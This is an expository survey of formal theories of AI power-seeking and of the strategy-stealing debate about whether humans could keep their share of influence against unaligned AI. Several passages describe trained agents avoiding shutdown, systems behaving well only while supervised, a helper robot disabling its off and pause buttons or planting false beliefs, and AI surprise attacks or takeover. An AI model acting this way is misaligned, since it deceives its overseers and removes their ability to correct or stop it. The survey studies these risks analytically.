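POWER can give odd results because it is calculated as if the agent knows its best plan. Turner and colleagues point out that anyone can pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define POWER relative to the plans an agent would actually use. In their example, two of five end positions are hidden among an enormous number of actions. With uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that can find three of the ends, and 5/6 for one that can find all five.

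*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorem to agents that don't choose optimally. The result covers any rule that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The rule is *retargetable* from A to B if a single relabelling turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If the rule is retargetable, at least as many relabellings of any setting favour B as favour A. If n relabellings work and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In Pac-Man, we can swap death with the cherry or with the apple, so n is 2, which matches the four rows against two in the table.

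Many rules qualify, including choosing an end position at random and learning the value of each action by trial and error. A rule that always chooses death does not qualify, because changing the setting does not affect it.

The result can reverse depending on whether the settings apply to moves or to outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If the rewards are attached to moves, a rule that picks the highest reward will usually choose one of the four fatal moves. If the rewards are attached to later outcomes, the rule will usually climb down, because far more outcomes are available to a living player. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying, but also less useful.

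They also speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable. An early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the game's first room, so no reward for items elsewhere could get it to leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for the key in the first room if the key's reward is higher than that of a sword in a later room. If we swap the two rewards, it will leave to get the sword.

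### POWER when several agents compete

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 forum post by Stavrianos and Turner, extends POWER to several agents. According to a later post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, the project proved that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

Let a player's power be the highest payoff she can expect if the other players keep their current plans. This is at least what she expects now, so the players' powers add up to at least the total expected payoff. In an equilibrium the two are equal, because no player can gain by changing only her own plan. So if a change in the game moves the players from one equilibrium to another with the same total, one player's power can rise only if another's falls.

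The sum of the players' power can be larger outside equilibrium. In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If both players toss their coins, each has a power of 1/2. If one of them always shows heads instead, the other's power rises to 1 because she could win every time. The first player's power is still 1/2 as long as the other keeps tossing, so the sum is 3/2.

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, so they have no reason to compete for power.

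### Random goals and trained goals

AI developers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than shuffle rewards, so some relabellings of the rewards are more likely than others. Turner and colleagues accept this, but argue that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take training into account by assuming that an agent learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent that can avoid shutdown in a new situation is likely to do so. Training rewards don't determine the value of situations that never arose in training, so an argument from relabellings is still possible. But the conclusion is about likelihood, so it depends on how probable each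 remaining goal is.

Training could also make a system more or less likely to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that lead to power-seeking. A system with such goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the resulting rewards would strengthen those goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses the possibility that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways. Developers could try to do this, whereas humans evolved without any such effort.

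The reward function may also not describe the trained system's goal. In a later note on Stavrianos's post, Turner warns against saying that rewards "incentivize" behaviour. He compares rewards to a learning rate for each piece of data, because they determine how training changes the network. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function applies to a trained system only if the system pursues something like that reward.

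In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that agents' desires are chosen at random. He finds that rational agents would still be biased towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their desires. In reply to critics, he says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. He considers his way of assigning probabilities to desires the natural place to object, but asks critics to say which distribution they would use instead.

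*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* draws on Gallow's distinction between the claim that power is a useful means to many ends and the claim that agents with those ends will pursue it. The detour example shows why the second claim doesn't follow from the first, since power may not be useful enough to justify the detour needed to get it.

Thorstad examined how far power-seeking theorems support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In the later *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he reviews the leading defences of the view that many goals lead to power-seeking, and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity.

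*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that agents will pursue power by default, but argues that its predictive value may be limited because we can't always rank options by power without knowing the agent's final goals. According to the paper, predictions should be better when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. One reason is that an agent that can bring about any outcome can copy every agent that faces at least one environment state, so it is at least as strong as any of them whatever its goals. Two lesser gains in power may be incomparable, as they were for the students.

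### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005. It is the most information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action can carry about the result, which is called the *channel capacity* from actions to results. It doesn't use goals. In a deterministic world, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can reach. The dead end in Pac-Man has an empowerment of 0 bits, and the junction has 1 bit.

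Empowerment behaves like POWER in our test. It never ranks the copied agent above the copier if the copier has actions that give each result with the same probabilities as the copied agent's actions. With ordinary morphisms, it can rank the copied agent higher. For example, if the other side offers its hand nine times out of ten, an agent that can shake hands has about 0.76 bits of empowerment, while an agent with no choice has 0, even though it can copy the first.

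Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary number of steps. In one of their examples, it alternates between two values as the number of steps switches between even and odd, so it never settles. Measuring only the final position also leaves out control along the way. Suppose one agent can choose where to be tomorrow and, separately, where to be the day after, while a second agent's choice for tomorrow also fixes its place the day after. If each choice is between two places, both agents have 1 bit of empowerment for either day, but the first has more control over the two days together. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the whole sequence of positions would fix this.

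### Freedom of choice in economics

Economists have traditionally tried to measure freedom of choice by comparing the sets of alternatives open to a person. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, argues that this leaves out other people. Someone who enjoys walking in a forest may feel less free when a new law lets his neighbours hunt there, even though he can still walk there. Bervoets therefore compares *game forms*, which are games without payoffs. From one person's point of view, a game form is a Cartesian frame.

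He studies two rankings based on the person's own preferences. The Max ranking compares the best outcomes that might occur, and the MaxMin ranking compares the best outcomes the person can guarantee. In his example, one restaurant bans smoking and another has a smoking area. A non-smoker likes others to be able to smoke a little but hates it when they smoke a lot. Max ranks the restaurant with the smoking area higher because the other guests might smoke only a little, while MaxMin ranks the restaurant with the ban higher because they might smoke a lot.

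MaxMin passes the copying test because it compares guaranteed payoffs, but Max fails, as the example of the drivers showed. For Max, Bervoets assumes that giving a person's neighbours more options never reduces that person's freedom, whereas for MaxMin he assumes that it never increases it. Comparing agents by copying fits the second assumption, because new options for others only add columns to a person's table. Bervoets considers both assumptions too extreme, since free speech lets neighbours share ideas as well as insults.

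Bervoets (2007), in *Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes*, proposes a ranking that doesn't use preferences. It counts the possible outcomes of the option that has the fewest, and treats a smaller count as more control. This ranking also passes the test, because a copied option can lead only to outcomes that the original could. But it is still a poor measure of power, because it gives a perfect score both to someone with a single option and a single outcome and to someone who can choose freely among a hundred outcomes. Bervoets acknowledges that he is measuring how predictable the outcome is rather than how much freedom the person has.

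*A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* uses two lists, the outcomes a person can bring about and the outcomes the person can rule out. If we take the outcomes as given, an agent who can copy another has everything on the other's lists, so counting the entries also ranks the copier at least as high. Rommeswinkel (2020), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, also considers how people behave. A person who is equally likely to choose an apple or a banana may get each as often as someone who receives one by lottery, but only the first person has chosen the fruit.

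### Human power as a goal for AI

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving AI systems the objective of increasing human power. The AI doesn't try to work out what people want. It considers a wide range of goals a person might have, and estimates the probability V(g) that the person could achieve each goal g. The person's power, in bits, is

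W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals. If ζ is greater than 1, reliable choices count for more. Suppose ζ = 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit.

This measure can put the copied agent above the copier, and here the failure is deliberate. Heitzig and Potham allow for people's mistakes, which become more common as the number of options grows. If each option serves a different goal, the best number of options is about

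(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β measures how reliably the person chooses the right one. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six. A person with six options then has 1.09 bits of power, and a person with twenty has only 0.65. The second person could copy the first by ignoring fourteen options, but the formula assumes that she will sometimes choose one of them by mistake.

When adding up power across people, Heitzig and Potham give more weight to those who have little. In their preferred version, taking away someone's last choice between two options is never worthwhile, however much power this gives another person who already has at least two options.

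A test of the idea used a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis also predicts less welcome behaviour. The robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them achieve more of their possible goals. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone, and it might also disable its pause button if it considered itself helpful enough. They call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

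## Whether aligned AI systems could copy the strategies of unaligned ones

An AI system is *aligned* with some people if it tries to do what they want. Suppose unaligned systems control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99% and have aligned systems to help them. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers whether people can then hope to decide what happens to at least 99% of the universe's resources in the long run.

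The argument divides humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, giving humans 99 of the 100 equal shares.

The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain it about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. People need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an unaligned AI that wants only to make paperclips, the standard example, already does.

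Christiano doesn't think the assumption is exactly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, said that "assumption" is a misleading word for something researchers are trying to make true. Christiano agreed that this research goal could use a better name.

### Taylor's theorem on coalitions

The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's 2017 post *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a *unit-sum game*, each of n players picks an action from the same list and receives a share of the payoff. Shares are never negative and add up to 1. They may depend on everyone's actions and on an unknown fact X about the world. The game is symmetric if, whenever players trade actions, they also trade shares.

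Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players can expect at least (k−1)/k of the shares, whatever X is, if it knows its opponents' plan. The proof divides the coalition into k−1 teams, each as large as the opposing side, and lets any players left over do as they like. Each team follows the opponents' plan, making its own random draws if the plan involves chance. By symmetry, every team expects the same share as the opponents. These k equal shares can't add up to more than 1, so the opponents expect at most 1/k. With k = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the shares.

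The proof requires the coalition to know its opponents' plan, but the plan doesn't have to be good. Suppose that three people and one AI each send a probe to one of a hundred planets, and only one planet has fuel. Those who find the fuel divide the shares equally, and if nobody finds it, each of the four gets a quarter. The AI chooses planet 37. If the people know this, they can send their probes there too, and together they get three quarters whether or not the fuel is there.

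If people don't know the AI's choice and have no idea where the fuel is, they can do no better than pick three different planets at random. If the fuel is on planet 37, there is a 3% chance that one of them finds it and splits it with the AI, so together they expect to get 1.5% of the fuel. Copying can therefore make up for not knowing where the fuel is only if people know where the AI is going.

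The guarantee also rises in steps, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, and a coalition whose size falls between two steps may get only the lower amount. For example, suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour divide a prize equally. (If all five choose the same colour, each gets a fifth.) Two of the players are AI systems working together, and one chooses red while the other chooses blue. If the three people all choose the same colour, they get nothing. If they don't, one of them shares the prize with one of the AI systems, so the people get only half of it despite being three fifths of the players.

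A minority has no such guarantee. In Taylor's example, each player chooses a number, and those who chose the most popular number divide the shares. If there are a thousand numbers, a majority can agree on one at random, and each outsider has only a one in a thousand chance of matching it. The majority then expects at least 99.9% of the shares. So if people held 49% of the resources instead of 99%, the argument wouldn't guarantee them any substantial share.

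Taylor points out that her proof doesn't require the whole majority to share a secret. Each team needs to coordinate its random draws only among its own members, and no team is larger than the opposing side. This addresses the concern that a small group has an advantage because it can keep secrets more easily.

She thinks a bigger problem is that good strategies depend on circumstances. A plan to mine the nearest mountain is no use to a group that lives on a plain. We would have to interpret each action in her game as a rule for turning an agent's circumstances into a plan, and she sees no obvious way to infer such a rule from another agent's behaviour.

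### What the copying would have to preserve

We can restate the assumption as a claim about frames. Each human group needs an order-based morphism from the AI's frame to its own, after a relabelling that turns influence for the AI into influence for the group. It also has to be able to use the strategy that the morphism provides. This makes four requirements:

1. The group has a suitable option for each of the AI's options.
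2. The rest of the world responds to the group as it would to the AI.
3. Influence gained for one goal is equally useful for another.
4. The group can find the strategy and carry it out.

Taylor's definition of symmetry meets the first two requirements, and measuring success in shares meets the third. She assumes the fourth by letting the majority know its opponents' plan. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail outside such a game. Some don't fit neatly under a single requirement, but sorting them by requirement shows where the objections and the later debate apply.

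### Having the same options

Christiano thinks the most important risk is that alignment turns out to be hard. If every very capable AI system wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips, and people with other values could not copy it. He lists *other alignment problems* separately because people also rely on companies, governments and other non-AI systems to act for them, and these may also serve some values more readily than others.

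The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the *alignment tax* in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* The term means the extra effort or resources needed to direct an AI system at the goal its users want. The tax might be higher for good goals than for other goals because good goals are harder to measure. For example, counting clicks is easier than telling whether a website has improved anyone's life.

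A one-time tax would matter little to a large majority. If people gained influence 10% less effectively than the AI, their expected share would fall from 99% to about 98.9%, assuming that influence is proportional to effective resources. A lasting difference in growth would matter much more. If the AI started with 1% of resources and grew them by 10% a year while people grew theirs by 5%, it would catch up in about 99 years. Anyone estimating the tax therefore has to specify whether it affects a group's starting position or its rate of growth.

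Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses "strategy-stealing" to mean that a single AI system is equally good at pursuing all the different things people might want. A system can lack this property even when there is no hostile rival. If it is much better at raising profits than at improving schools, it will shift the world towards profits, even though its users care about both. The values that are easiest to specify then gain at the expense of the rest.

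One reply to Hubinger is to ask why people couldn't tell the system to hold back on pursuing the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. That might work for one system with no competitors. But in a race, holding back is a disadvantage, so the problem Hubinger describes could become the one Christiano describes.

### Getting the same response

Several of Christiano's failure modes concern what others can do to people but not to an unaligned AI. The simplest is *human fragility*. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people couldn't usefully make the same threat against it. Machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure, so people might have the advantage instead.

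*Persuasion as fragility* arises when an aligned system does whatever a certain person wants, because a rival can then redirect the system by changing what that person wants. People could protect themselves by avoiding anyone who might manipulate them, but they may not be willing to live like that. *Asymmetric persuasion* is the possibility that some values are easier to talk people into than others, in which case a campaign that works for one cause would fail for another.

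*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence about this kind of influence. Among 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, judgment of what matters, or actions. But an assistant that sometimes misleads its user is very different from an AI that is trying to change someone's values. The study also doesn't show whether an aligned system could defend its user, or persuade people as well as an unaligned one.

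In *value-sensitive bargaining*, the outcome depends on what each side is willing to lose. A minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. A majority that wants the world to survive can't make the same threat credibly, even if it has the same weapons.

An example from the later debate shows that an agent can suffer for its values even when nobody carries out a threat. A and B are competing for a prize, with these payoffs:

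| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button. If A passes, B has the same choices. If either player presses the button, that player has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise both lose. If both pass, each wins half the time.

If B gets a turn, it prefers pressing (1.8 on average) to passing (1.5). A therefore expects 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering. It surrenders, and B gets 3 without taking any risk. B also does better than A if B moves first. It presses the button and expects 1.8, while A expects 1.2. Both have the same options, but A is at a disadvantage because it would rather B win than both lose. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply because the payoffs don't add up to a fixed total.

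Christiano also mentions *weird stuff with simulations*, the possibility that civilisations like ours exist inside simulations and that part of our influence comes from affecting how those simulations turn out. He has no particular reason to think this would break the assumption, but he has little idea what the best strategies would be in that case.

One commenter on Christiano's argument objected that a hidden AI might wipe out humanity in a single surprise attack. To copy this strategy, people would have to destroy the AI first, which they couldn't do without knowing it existed. Another commenter replied that the assumption requires only that a good strategy exist, and that Christiano's list already covers such cases. The first still objected that an AI with 1% of the resources could end up with everything.

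Literal copying would be a strange response to this danger, because each of the 99 human groups would have to hide and prepare to destroy everyone else, including the other 98. If the game were symmetric and one party survived, the survivor would be a human group 99% of the time, so humans would keep 99% of the expected influence even though most of them would be dead. The model measures influence but not the harm done to gain it. Christiano notes that a large majority can instead stop a minority from doing something harmful. To do that, the majority would still have to detect the threat in time.

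### Using influence for a different goal

The third requirement is easiest to meet when the strategy is to make money. An aligned system can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser. Both can act the same way until the end, when the maximiser makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes whatever it considers good.

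Influence is not always easy to transfer. To illustrate *value drift over generations*, Christiano describes a 16th-century noble who has very specific wishes for the future but no reliable way to make later generations share them. A noble who is happy to let later generations decide only has to make sure that they exist. Christiano considers such drift the most obvious way the assumption has failed in the past, but he worries about it less than about drift towards an AI's values, because he sees good reasons to let later generations have their way.

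*Recklessness* can also give an agent an advantage. An agent that doesn't mind risking the destruction of the world can use productive but dangerous technologies that others avoid. The others could copy this strategy, but they would be accepting a risk that matters to them.

People also care about things besides the distant future. Suppose an AI with 1% of the resources spends everything on long-run influence, while people spend a tenth of their 99%. The AI then accounts for about 9% of the total spending on long-run influence. Christiano thinks this would be a one-time advantage, and that a majority could recover some of it, for example by taxing savers. Wei Dai replies that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value if they would later wish they had cared more about the long term.

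Carlsmith's main example goes further. He imagines agents with "locust-like" values, which want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and have no other use for them. We can see the difficulty in a simple model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to what they spend. If they spend a and b, the first player ends up with

(½ − a) + a/(a + b),

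measured in galaxies. If both value what they keep as much as what they win, each spends a quarter of a galaxy and ends up with three quarters. They would both prefer to spend almost nothing and divide the second galaxy equally, which would leave them with nearly one galaxy each.

Now suppose the second player is a locust, which cares only about its share of the new galaxy and spends its entire half to get it.

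| first player's situation | resources left at the end | share of the second galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary rival, best reply | 0.75 | 50% |
| locust, best reply | 0.59 | 29% |
| locust, copy its strategy | 0.50 | 50% |

The first player can get an equal share of the new galaxy by copying the locust, but it would have nothing left of the old one. It does better by accepting a smaller share of the new galaxy. The locust has no reason to agree to a deal to spend less, because that would cut its share from 71% to 50%.

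Carlsmith distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from *negative-sum dynamics*, in which competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Two ordinary rivals in the model have a reason to make a deal, but a locust doesn't. He lists other possible disadvantages of good values, such as a refusal to lie or steal, a dislike of strategies that cause suffering, and the time good agents spend considering whether they are making a mistake.

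When an audience member pointed out that bad values can have similar disadvantages, Carlsmith agreed that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick the rival from all possible value systems and it would be very surprising if none had an advantage over ours. Locusts are worrying only if something creates them or if competition gradually favours values like theirs. Preventing either might require limits on which kinds of agents people may create, or on growth and space travel. Carlsmith finds that degree of control frightening too, although he thinks the best futures probably require some of it.

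The model also assumes that using more resources always wins a larger share. Some participants in a related debate doubt this, because they expect that a civilisation could send probes everywhere at close to the speed of light with a small fraction of its resources, and that using more would gain almost nothing. Others reply that it could still use the extra resources to build more ships, including warships.

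A similar disagreement appears in the comments on Carlsmith's talk. One commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, since whoever arrives first can protect distant resources with little effort. On this view, leaving locusts alone would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter acknowledges that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. These percentages are informal guesses, and we have no observations of space warfare to check them against.

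The replies add two more possible failures. The first is *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical process in which empty space changes into a different state and destroys everything in the region it reaches. If agents could trigger it, one with very few resources could ruin the future for everyone unless someone policed every part of space. The commenter with the 80% estimate thinks it about 40% likely that something like this is possible. Vacuum decay violates the assumption that shares add up to 1, because nobody gets the resources it destroys.

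The second is a race to launch space probes. Agents that want to think carefully before they settle the universe would fall behind those that don't. A hasty launch could also make it harder to set up protection against vacuum decay or locusts. The cautious agents could copy the early launch, but they would have to give up the time they wanted for reflection.

### Finding the strategy and carrying it out

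Even if a good strategy exists, people may not be able to coordinate well enough to use it. The last of Christiano's failure modes, *short-term unity and coordination*, is that unaligned systems may work together more easily than people do. Systems with clearly stated goals could agree on a precise compromise and act as one, whereas people who want to keep their options open have to agree on how to govern whatever they build together. If large coalitions are much more efficient, the AI systems with 1% of the resources may form one that no human group of the same size can match. Christiano expects human institutions to cope well enough that this won't be a major problem.

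Wei Dai raises a more basic difficulty in the comments on Christiano's post. Christiano wants AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning roughly that they help their users while keeping them informed and in control. But people make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and may not understand a complex or subtle strategy. A system that accepts these limits will lose to a rival that plans without them.

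He compares this to a game of chess against a superhuman opponent. A player may know that the opponent is getting better positions but not know what to do about it. The player can keep up only by letting another chess program choose every move, and that program plays to win, whether or not its moves make sense to the player.

Christiano replies that users don't have to understand the strategy. They can ask their AI to make money and keep them in control of it, or to gain influence that they can use later. He expects people to train this AI on the judgments of an even smarter one, which would know whatever unaligned systems know about which resources are useful.

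Wei Dai objects that Christiano's earlier proposals described much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspects that Christiano uses "short-term preferences" to mean narrow requests when arguing that a system is safe, and broad ones when arguing that it is competitive. Christiano answers that the narrow examples describe only one step in training. He takes "preferences" to mean what users would want if they had thought carefully, which can differ from what they say now.

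Another commenter, riceissa, objects that people often change their minds when they think carefully, so a system that follows their considered preferences may make its present users unhappy. Christiano expects a well-calibrated system with a good understanding of people to be right on average about when to do this.

His reply makes the AI's strategy available to people in principle, but it changes what being in charge means. The chess player can see from the final position who won, but people who ask an AI to protect their influence over the distant future may not be able to tell whether it is succeeding until it is too late to change course. They would have to trust the system's account of what they would approve of, and whether they can trust it is again a question about alignment.

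Christiano is also concerned that, even if researchers know how to align AI, some people may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time. Each such decision makes the human majority smaller.

### Whether people would keep their share

The 99% in Christiano's argument is a starting share that may not last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden jump in AI capabilities. Economies and states broadly serve people, partly because they depend on human work. Even the cruellest governments have needed human workers and soldiers, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet their basic needs could collapse. If AI systems did all this work, those limits would disappear.

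Carlsmith agrees that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive, but he doesn't think this determines what happens to human values. A parent can hire a security guard, whose labour then serves the parent's values. People might likewise own resources and have AI systems defend them.

One response to *Gradual Disempowerment* uses the strategy-stealing assumption to argue that if everyone has an aligned AI representative, people should be able to keep roughly their present share of influence, apart from what they choose to spend. The argument is that people already own capital, and capable AI would make good representation very cheap. The reply in the paper's defense is that competition takes place at many levels, and even people with good representatives may find it hard to coordinate. For example, factions within a government might keep rewriting its AI system's instructions until the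 system mainly served to expand the government's own power.

The response is most convincing for people who own a lot. Many people's influence comes mainly from their work, their votes and their ability to refuse to cooperate. An AI representative can protect someone's savings, but it can't create demand for their labour. Humans as a group could therefore keep 99% of the resources while most individuals lost nearly all their influence. Christiano's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the combined share of all human groups.

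People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems, and *Who's in Charge?* describes this intermediate stage. If the assistants distort their users' values and the teams still outperform people who work alone, important work may increasingly reflect values that nobody would have chosen, even if no AI is hostile. The measured rate of less than one in a thousand is for single conversations, so it doesn't measure how such effects might build up across an economy.

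*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. In at least one of them, nobody challenges the AI systems. People who noticed they were losing influence might slow the technology down or change who controls it. Whether they could do so in time depends partly on how much influence they still had by then.
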